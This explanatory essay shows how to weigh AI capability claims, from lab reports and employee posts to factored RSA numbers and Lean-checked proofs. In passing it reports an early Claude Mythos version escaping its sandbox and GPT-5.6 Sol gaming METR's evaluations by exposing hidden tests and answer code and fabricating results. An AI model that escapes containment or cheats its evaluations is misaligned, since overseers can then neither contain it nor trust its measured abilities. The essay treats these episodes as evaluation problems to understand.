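"Speed-up" can mean two different things. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's November estimate compared the recent pace with that of earlier years. AI can also make individual researchers much faster without speeding up the whole company as much, because research also needs computing power. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that overall research would probably double in speed only when individual researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. So an employee who reports working three times as fast and a company that reports less than a doubling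 can both be right.

Outside checks can also arrive late. Anthropic's report covered the situation up to 15 July, and METR's review came out 113 days later. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to oversee Anthropic's mission, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

### Claude Mythos Preview

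In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability, and faced suspicion that it was exaggerating that ability. The organizations got access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

Some of the evidence was anecdotal. In an article reposted by Fred Talks (2026), Kai Williams writes that an early version of the model emailed Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman to say it had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This is evidence that the model got out once. To judge its hacking ability in general, readers would also need to know how secure the sandbox was and how often the model had tried to escape.

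Epoch AI and METR tested an early version of Mythos before the announcement, but they tested how well it could work on its own, not how well it could hack. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on hacking in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The review found it unclear whether the model had brought a practical gain in finding flaws.

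Anthropic's Firefox test gave the model known bugs to exploit, meaning to turn into working attacks, so even a perfect score would have been no evidence that it could find new ones. A long list of newly discovered bugs would not show an advantage over an older model or a human team unless someone also measured how many they could find with the same budget. People who dismissed the announcement as hype were wrong about exploitation, but the public evidence didn't support the stronger conclusion that Mythos could find many flaws that other tools would have missed.

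Anthropic also said that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research rather than help from earlier AI models, and that it had confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. It called this its most direct evidence on the question, but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". Seven months later, METR judged that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. This judgment is consistent with Anthropic's account but does not confirm what happened with Mythos Preview.

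Wider access only partly solved the problem. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. An outsider testing its hacking ability might therefore have been measuring the weaker model or the safeguards.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol directly, and still couldn't say how capable it was. METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon. It has people do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to the model's results:

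p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and p is the model's chance of success. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the benchmark formula of Ho and colleagues, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

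GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate depended on how it counted these attempts, as METR reported in June 2026:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
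|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The estimates vary this much because a strong model solves most short tasks, so its failures on long ones largely determine where the curve falls. If many of those failures become successes, few remain to bring the curve down, and the estimate moves beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

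The right way to count cheating attempts depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants the model to do a job properly should count them as failures, but this may understate what the model can do, because it might also have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts would be misleading if the model cheated mainly on tasks it could not otherwise do, and it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, so a headline that GPT-5.6 Sol "can do 270 hours of work" would misrepresent its report.

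METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion relied partly on the developer's own results.

METR's conclusion also did not confirm all of OpenAI's claim. OpenAI stated in the system card that none of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR wrote only that it did not believe Sol had reached "Critical", a higher threshold. That would also be true of a model that had reached High but not Critical.

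The two organizations agreed about the cheating. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged in its card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. The measurement problem continued after this model. In November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

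METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misbehavior, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. A later model that appears to cheat less often may be more honest, or it may have learned to hide its cheating. METR thinks that evaluators cannot tell which by testing a model before release, and that they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

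## What can an employee's social media post establish?

How much an employee's post establishes depends mainly on how its author got the information. Readers may not know whether the author ran the experiment or heard about it secondhand. Unlike a system card, a post may also lack a fixed text and a company that answers for it, and its author can quickly delete it.

### How the author knows

Some posts are first-hand reports. In July 2025, Alexander Wei, who led a small team at OpenAI, announced on X that the team's model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because Wei had done the work, the post deserved about as much trust as a paragraph on the company's website. People with direct knowledge are also often the only source for claims about how a result was produced. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level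 Math*, Wei said that the final push had taken only a couple of months.

A colleague's post repeating the claim is weaker evidence, even if the colleague is senior, because people at a lab don't always know what its other teams are doing. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that the Olympiad result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI".

Hints are harder to interpret. In August 2026, a member of the OpenAI team that had just announced ten mathematical results wrote "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)", according to *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, a forum post that collected reactions. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Five weeks after that post, OpenAI announced that it had resolved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. The "(yet)" was probably optimism rather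 than the inside knowledge it resembles in hindsight, because by OpenAI's account it started work on those problems only in September.

An opinion, such as the phrase "moving into the AGI era" from Greg Brockman's account, is evidence of what its author thinks or wants others to think.

A rumor from unnamed insiders set off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's statement that on 1 September it "heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved". The rumors had some basis, because Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. The two mathematicians heard that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic had resolved "a major open problem". The two versions disagree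 on the number of problems solved, and the second credits Anthropic with work that was partly Buckmaster's. The rumor was a sensible reason for OpenAI to run an experiment, but a newspaper that printed it as fact would have got the details wrong.

### What makes a post worth more

A precise post gives others something to check. When mathematicians set AI models ten unpublished research problems, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, posted that at least six of OpenAI's solutions had "a high chance of being correct", and listed them as 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The Sociable also reports that OpenAI counted five, leaving out problem 2. Because both counts list the problems, a mathematician who wants to know what changed can go straight to the proof for problem 2. But Pachocki attributed the judgment to feedback from unnamed experts, so readers could not ask them what they had checked.

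An attached output, such as Alpöge's note on the Riemann hypothesis, helps even more. If nothing is attached, the next best thing is a named expert in that particular subject who can say whether the claim is right.

It also matters whether the author corrects mistakes in public. OpenAI keeps a history file alongside the hundreds of mathematical results it released on 6 October 2026. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, and called this normal for mathematics at the frontier. Someone who cites one of those papers can check the file to see whether it has been withdrawn or repaired. When an author deletes a wrong post on X, later readers usually find no explanation of the error at that address.

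### Ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, and many are still unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff and others posted about what GPT-5 had done with the list. The quotations below come from eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025).

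| Author | Wording | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sébastien Bubeck, OpenAI researcher, 12 October | GPT-5 "solved" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago" | People had already solved the problem |
| Mark Sellke, mathematician | GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" | A list described the problems as open |
| Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science | GPT-5 "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" | Nobody had solved the problems before |
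| Thomas Bloom, owner of the list | GPT-5 "found references, which solved these problems" | People had already solved the problems, and the list was out of date |

The claim changed between Sellke's post and Weil's, from problems "listed as open" on a website to problems "previously unsolved" by anyone. Weil also wrote that the problems had "all been open for decades", so his post can't be read as referring only to the website's listing. The word "found" made the mistake easy, since it can mean either locating an existing proof or working out a new one. Bubeck's first post had guarded against this by putting "solved" in quotation marks and crediting the earlier work.

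An employee who knows what a model did can still describe it unclearly. Weil may have misread Sellke, but The Decoder is harder on Bubeck, who knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a paper with a solution. Because Bloom had applied the label himself, his reply matters more than that of Demis Hassabis, the head of rival lab Google DeepMind, who called the episode "embarrassing". Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Weil's post was gone by 20 October and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized.

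GPT-5 had actually found published solutions that the person who maintains the list had missed. This kind of search is useful, especially where papers are scattered and their authors use different terms for the same thing. Bloom called the model's literature search "already useful and impressive enough".

Some of the criticism was also overstated. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But Bubeck's post had credited the people who solved problem 339, and it was Weil who credited GPT-5 with solving the ten.

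The episode is weak evidence of what AI can do with Erdős problems now. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and adds that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. In August, an early version of OpenAI's Astra model resolved three more Erdős problems (146, 180 and 183), according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

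According to a reader's comment at Understanding AI, Google DeepMind also tried nearly every open Erdős problem that had already been formalized, along with formalized conjectures about integer sequences, and proved or refuted 5–10% of them. The claim is secondhand, but the reader linked to the paper, so anyone can check it.

Many of the problems on Bloom's list are minor, so a count of solved problems can mislead. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 of the more significant ones. Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five problems that significant by August 2026. Weil's claim that an OpenAI model had solved previously unsolved Erdős problems was false when he made it in October 2025, though it would have been true within a year.

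### The Olympiad medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Wei's post of 19 July 2025 was at least as boastful as Weil's, but it gave readers much more to check. Wei wrote that the model had worked under the contestants' conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Wei also wrote that three former Olympiad medalists had graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. OpenAI published the proofs.

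The model had solved the first five problems, for 35 points out of 42. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* points out that this was exactly the threshold for gold, so losing one point would have meant silver. That made the choice of graders important, and OpenAI had chosen its own. Thang Luong, who worked on Google DeepMind's Olympiad entry, objected that the official marking guide was not public and that nobody could claim a medal without being graded against it. Luong worked for a competitor, but he was right that OpenAI's score was unofficial.

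Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that its own model had also scored 35. In this case the Olympiad's coordinators had graded the proofs by the same standards they used for the students. Google disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions.

Official graders awarded Google's proofs 35 points, but the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organizers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped. Google's claims about how its model produced the proofs therefore had no more outside support than OpenAI's.

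Mathematicians have broadly accepted OpenAI's five proofs as correct, though the exact score comes from graders the company picked. Google's result indirectly supports OpenAI's, because Google's language model reached that level in the same month.

Wei also claimed more broadly that the methods were general, and told Scientific American that the aim was to develop methods that "don't just work for math". The Olympiad proofs could not show that the methods worked outside math. Some support came that September, when OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students. The contest's own judging system checked the programs.

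The announcement also led to a dispute about its timing, which has no bearing on the proofs. A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* wrote, citing a friend, that the organizers had asked companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony, and that OpenAI had not even waited for the ceremony. Brown said that an organizer had asked OpenAI to wait until the ceremony was over, and that the company had done so.

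### The rumor of 500 attempts

OpenAI announced its ten results on 1 August 2026 without stating how many problems it had tried. Willison (2026) noted this the same day in a piece also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Brown acknowledged that the model had failed on other problems but gave no number. Marcus complained in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* that OpenAI had supplied "a numerator without a denominator".

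On 2 September, a Mastodon user called theHigherGeometer (2026) posted that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions, and calculated a success rate of about 2%. The post quoted a blog entry of 23 August from the site of the number theorist Frank Calegari, which attributed the figure to "word on the math streets of SF". Neither the post nor the blog entry named anyone who had seen the list of problems.

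The blog made clear that this was hearsay by using the phrase "word on the math streets", and TheHigherGeometer also put "inside sources" in quotation marks. But a rate of 2% looks like a statistic, and anyone who repeats it without the surrounding words is presenting gossip as data.

Even if the figure of 500 problems were right, the success rate would still be unknown. OpenAI called the ten results "a selection", so the model may have solved other problems that the company left out. If it solved 30 of the 500, for instance, the rate would be 6%.

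OpenAI did publish such figures with a later set of results in October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced statistics on attempted problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. These figures do not confirm or refute the rumor, because they come from a different set of problems and a newer internal model, the one behind the Navier–Stokes result. Astra's success rate could have been 2% in the summer and its successor's 9% in the autumn, or the 500 could be a guess. A writer who needs a success rate should use a published one and state which model and which problems it belongs to.

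### Saving and citing posts

Weil's post survives in a screenshot that The Decoder published. Screenshots are easy to fake, so a reporter should also save the page with an independent service whose copies the reporter can't alter, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine or Perma.cc. These services sometimes save only a login screen or an empty frame from social media sites. Opening the saved copy at once will show whether the text is there.

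The post being answered or quoted needs saving too. Without Sellke's words, a reader of Weil's post cannot see where the mistake came in.

Times should be in UTC. TheHigherGeometer's post went up at 23:22 UTC on 2 September, when it was already 3 September in Sydney. If a post on X has disappeared but its link survives, the long number in the link still gives the time of posting, because X builds the time into it:

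t = ⌊ID / 2²²⌋ + 1,288,834,974,657

Here t is in milliseconds since the start of 1970 (UTC), and the brackets mean rounding down. TechSpot linked to a post by Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, about the October results. The post's number is 2107609087902941646. Dividing by 2²² gives 502,493,164,039, and adding the constant gives 1,791,328,138,696, which is 23:08:58 on 6 October 2026. This date can expose a screenshot with the wrong date but not one with altered text, because the number doesn't encode the post's wording.

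Authors can also edit posts without deleting them. X lets paying users do so for a limited time after posting, and a company can change its own web pages at any time. On 1 August, Willison quoted OpenAI as saying that the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes a more modest sentence from the same post, in which each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". A critic who quotes one of these sentences and links only to the live page will seem to have invented it if the page now has the other.

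The reported cost of those results may depend on which version of OpenAI's page was read. Willison reported less than $2,000 for each problem, while one saved copy of the page reads as if roughly $2,000 had covered all ten, a tenfold difference. Dated copies are needed to tell whether OpenAI changed the sentence or a reader misunderstood it.

Quotations can also change. eWeek and Nusca quote Bloom as calling Weil's post a "misrepresentation", while The Decoder has the milder "misinterpretation". Bloom's own post is the safer source for a quotation, since news sites may have copied from one another.

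A citation should give the author's name and job at the time, the platform, the date, the exact words, and links to both the original and the saved copy. If the writer never saw the original, the citation should name the source that preserved the text. For Weil's post, it could read: "Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, on X, October 2025; since deleted, text from a screenshot in The Decoder". If the author has corrected or withdrawn the claim, that belongs next to the quotation, because many readers won't follow the link.

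## Which claims can be checked without access to the model?

Some posts include an output that readers can test themselves, so it hardly matters who wrote the post or why. Such outputs are most useful as evidence when checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Readers can check the factors of a number in a second, but checking a written proof can take several experts months.

### Factored numbers

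RSA, an encryption method widely used on the internet, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can take an enormous amount of computing.

Finding the factors of 8,633 by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, ending with 89. A reader who is told that the factors are 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication, whether they came from a mathematician, an AI model or a lucky guess.

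The same check works for RSA-896, a 270-digit number from an old factoring challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) contains the number, its two 135-digit factors, and one sentence in which Stephen Weis states that he factored it with Claude on 19 September. A computer can multiply the factors in well under a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so the product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A forger could easily match these digits, so only the full multiplication confirms the factors.

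Readers can't use the factors to confirm the following production claims about how Weis found them. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis works at Anthropic and used idle graphics processors (GPUs). Eisele (2026) writes in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That implies some 1,100 processors running at once.

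The previous record is an even clearer case. Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced the factors of the 260-digit RSA-260 in a viral social media post, and the factors are correct. The post credited "good old pencil and paper", probably as a joke. Hall questioned that explanation in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* A report by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz gives a likelier one in its title, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* ("RSA-260 factored, with GPUs and AI agents helping to set the new record").

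*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, attributes the factoring of RSA-260, RSA-270 and RSA-896 in 2026 to faster engineering, with no new mathematics. It estimates that RSA-2048, a standard key size, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method, so these records don't mean that RSA encryption is about to fail.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Few mathematical results can be checked by multiplication, but a formal proof is nearly as easy to check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms,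 however strange the proof is.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It states that the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This would give the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

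On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked on the fluid equations with Buckmaster, posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a prose version had exceeded 250,000 pages and Alpöge had chosen not to publish it. Alpöge also admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Instead of a paper, he released an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines of code and no comments.

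Judged only by its source, this was a poor announcement. An employee posted it on a personal website the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge said the cynical reading of the timing was false. The sketch of the argument made no sense to experts, one of whom told Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, "It reads like it was written by an insane person." In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had improved a related result while trying. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that forecasters had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10%.

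The expert who complained about the note added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." That was reason enough, because within a day mathematicians and programmers outside Anthropic had run the checks, and readers no longer had to rely on their initial estimate of whether the claim was true.

### Buzzard's four tests

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published advice for this situation on his blog, Xena. His post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask before believing that AI-written Lean code proves a theorem.

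The first thing to check is whether the statement in Lean matches the one mathematicians have in mind. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short piece of Lean code that asserts this for all natural numbers a, b and c looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the code as a statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous, because Lean can then correctly report the easy one as proved.

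Alpöge's proof passed this test because the statement was not his. It came from Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal 16 months earlier. In ordinary notation, it reads

ζ(s) = 0, s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} and s ≠ 1 ⟹ Re(s) = 1/2

The negative even numbers are the well-understood exceptions, and the zeta function has no finite value at 1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted this definition, and nobody could have tailored it to fit a proof that did not yet exist.

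The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Checking this can require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem by Claude, his own machine ran out of memory, and he refused to say anything about the result until Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files.

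Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of Alpöge's files at MIT with no errors (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), finishing at 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. By the next day, dozens of people had done the same and obtained identical copies of the exported proof, a single file that other programs can check. Sutherland ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, but he published the exported proof, its digital fingerprint and the commands, so anyone with a big enough machine can repeat the work without AI.

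Buzzard's third question is whether the code proves the statement it appears to prove. A file can contain a theorem named "riemannHypothesis" and still prove something else, for instance if an earlier file has changed a definition or assumed an extra axiom. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statements, left the proofs blank and relied on no code except Mathlib. Two programs, Comparator and a mode of another checker called con-leche, compared this file with Alpöge's and found that the theorems matched. The con-leche comparison, which finished at 21:19 UTC on the first day, covered the Riemann hypothesis and four other theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. All five rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

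A proof could still exploit a fault in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown a bug that let Lean mark an absurdly short proof as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to and including 4.33.1, which compiled Alpöge's files, so a clean build would not have been enough to rule out an exploit.

The remedy is to run the exported proof through other, independently written checkers, which are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in just over three. Lean4lean also accepted every file, though five passed only after Sutherland raised its default limit on the number of steps. The versions of con-leche and a sister program bundled with the latest Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one of the constructions in the proof,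 which the newer con-leche did support.

The proof checker con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he built it that year, after AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers and people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug to avoid the real work. He considered that worry theoretical and had not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to.

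Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria, and wrote that they had "full confidence" in it. The proof could be wrong only if several separately written programs all had unnoticed faults that let the same error through.

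A few slow runs finished later. Lean's own kernel had accepted every file, but its pass over the complete exported proof was still running on the morning of 22 November, and Maier reports that Buzzard was waiting for the full Comparator run. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, who had already checked the long version at the University of Waterloo, ran Comparator on the short one (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Six kernels accepted it on 26 November in a five-hour run.

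In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object to calling any of this a proof, because they think a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They have a point about what mathematicians want. Nobody could explain Alpöge's argument from end to end when he released it, and two days later Rubinstein's draft guide, written with several AI models, was 265 pages long and still depended on 13 unproved hypotheses. But their objection is about the purpose of mathematics. It gives no reason to doubt that the zeros are on the line, and theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer need that assumption.

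### Who checks the statement?

The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case for formal checking because its statement is short and Mathlib already contained every term. Many problems need far more new definitions. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, that relies on over 10,000 lines of them. A person would have to read most of these definitions to be sure that the Lean statement matches the actual conjecture, before anyone tried to prove it.

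The startup Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The crucial definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups, take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a theorem that gives a complete list, because a wrongly defined group would leave the real one off and probably make the theorem false. A proof would be poor evidence that a statement is correct if a mistake in the definitions could make it easier to prove.

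Of the results in OpenAI's October release, 290 came with Lean code, and Buzzard counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved more than that, but a reader who sees a file marked "Lean" next to a paper could easily assume that a computer has checked the main result. Buzzard expected the remaining files to pass his tests, though nobody had systematically run those tests when he wrote.

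### A Lean proof beside a different written proof

A computer can also confirm a theorem without confirming the paper about it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the school-level problem of showing that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an OpenAI chatbot a proof that wrongly factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it, although the original argument was still wrong.

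This can happen because the AI succeeds as soon as Lean accepts its code. If a step in the written proof fails, the easiest fix may be to replace that step.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written proof on the Navier–Stokes equations with the Lean code published beside it, and found two clear mismatches. In one lemma, the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code needs m + 5, so its estimate is weaker. In an estimate involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. OpenAI's chatbot described each mismatch in a little over three minutes once they had directed it to the passage, but confirming its answers took careful work by hand.

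They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof contains an error. The first mismatch shows that the theorem does not need the stronger estimate. The danger is that a mathematician might take that estimate from the paper and use it elsewhere, wrongly believing that a computer has checked it.

OpenAI can fairly answer that it promised less than its critics were looking for. It describes its code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, as formalizations of "the results presented in" the two papers, which can mean the theorems without every step of the argument. The code includes a formal statement that for every positive viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flow) there are smooth starting conditions and forces for which no smooth solution lasts forever. This covers two of the outcomes listed in the official prize problem.

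Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to predict whether any given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it. Their theorem concerns methods that would work for every possible text, so experts can still compare one paper with one body of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did. Torres points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge's proof avoided the problem of translation because there was no written version for the code to differ from.

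### What people add

Experts can explain a proof and judge what a proof assistant's kernel doesn't check, such as whether the result is new, whether it answers the question people cared about, and whose earlier work it uses. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was unusual among recent AI proofs because human experts had explained it by mid-October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

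OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory had both kinds of check. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which the proof rests, which Lean does not check.

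A second result from the same day got a different kind of confirmation. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a formula combines n true-or-false variables into conditions of three variables each, and the task is to find values that satisfy every condition. Checking a proposed solution is easy. Finding one by trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, over 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could avoid this kind of growth, so that for some fixed δ > 0 the running time must be at least about

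2^(δn)

OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis by finding a method whose exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Running the method on examples could not have confirmed this, because the claim is about what happens as formulas grow without limit. It needed a proof, which OpenAI supplied in Lean.

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found ten days before OpenAI's announcement. These new proofs are better evidence than more runs of the same Lean file would have been, because writing a new proof requires stating the problem from scratch, which would probably have exposed a mistake in OpenAI's formal statement. Other people can also read, teach and improve a short proof.

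Without a formal version, checking can take far longer and end less clearly. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months studying the manuscript. Vakil posted an update some eight hours after the draft went up, because several readers had used AI models to look for problems and had reported some. Williams wrote on 24 November that mathematicians were still working through the draft.

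### Software flaws

A report of a software flaw can be checked if it includes an input that makes the program misbehave. The program's maintainers can run that input to confirm the flaw, regardless of whether a person or an AI found it. The public often has to wait, since finders usually keep the details of an unrepaired flaw secret so that attackers can't use them.

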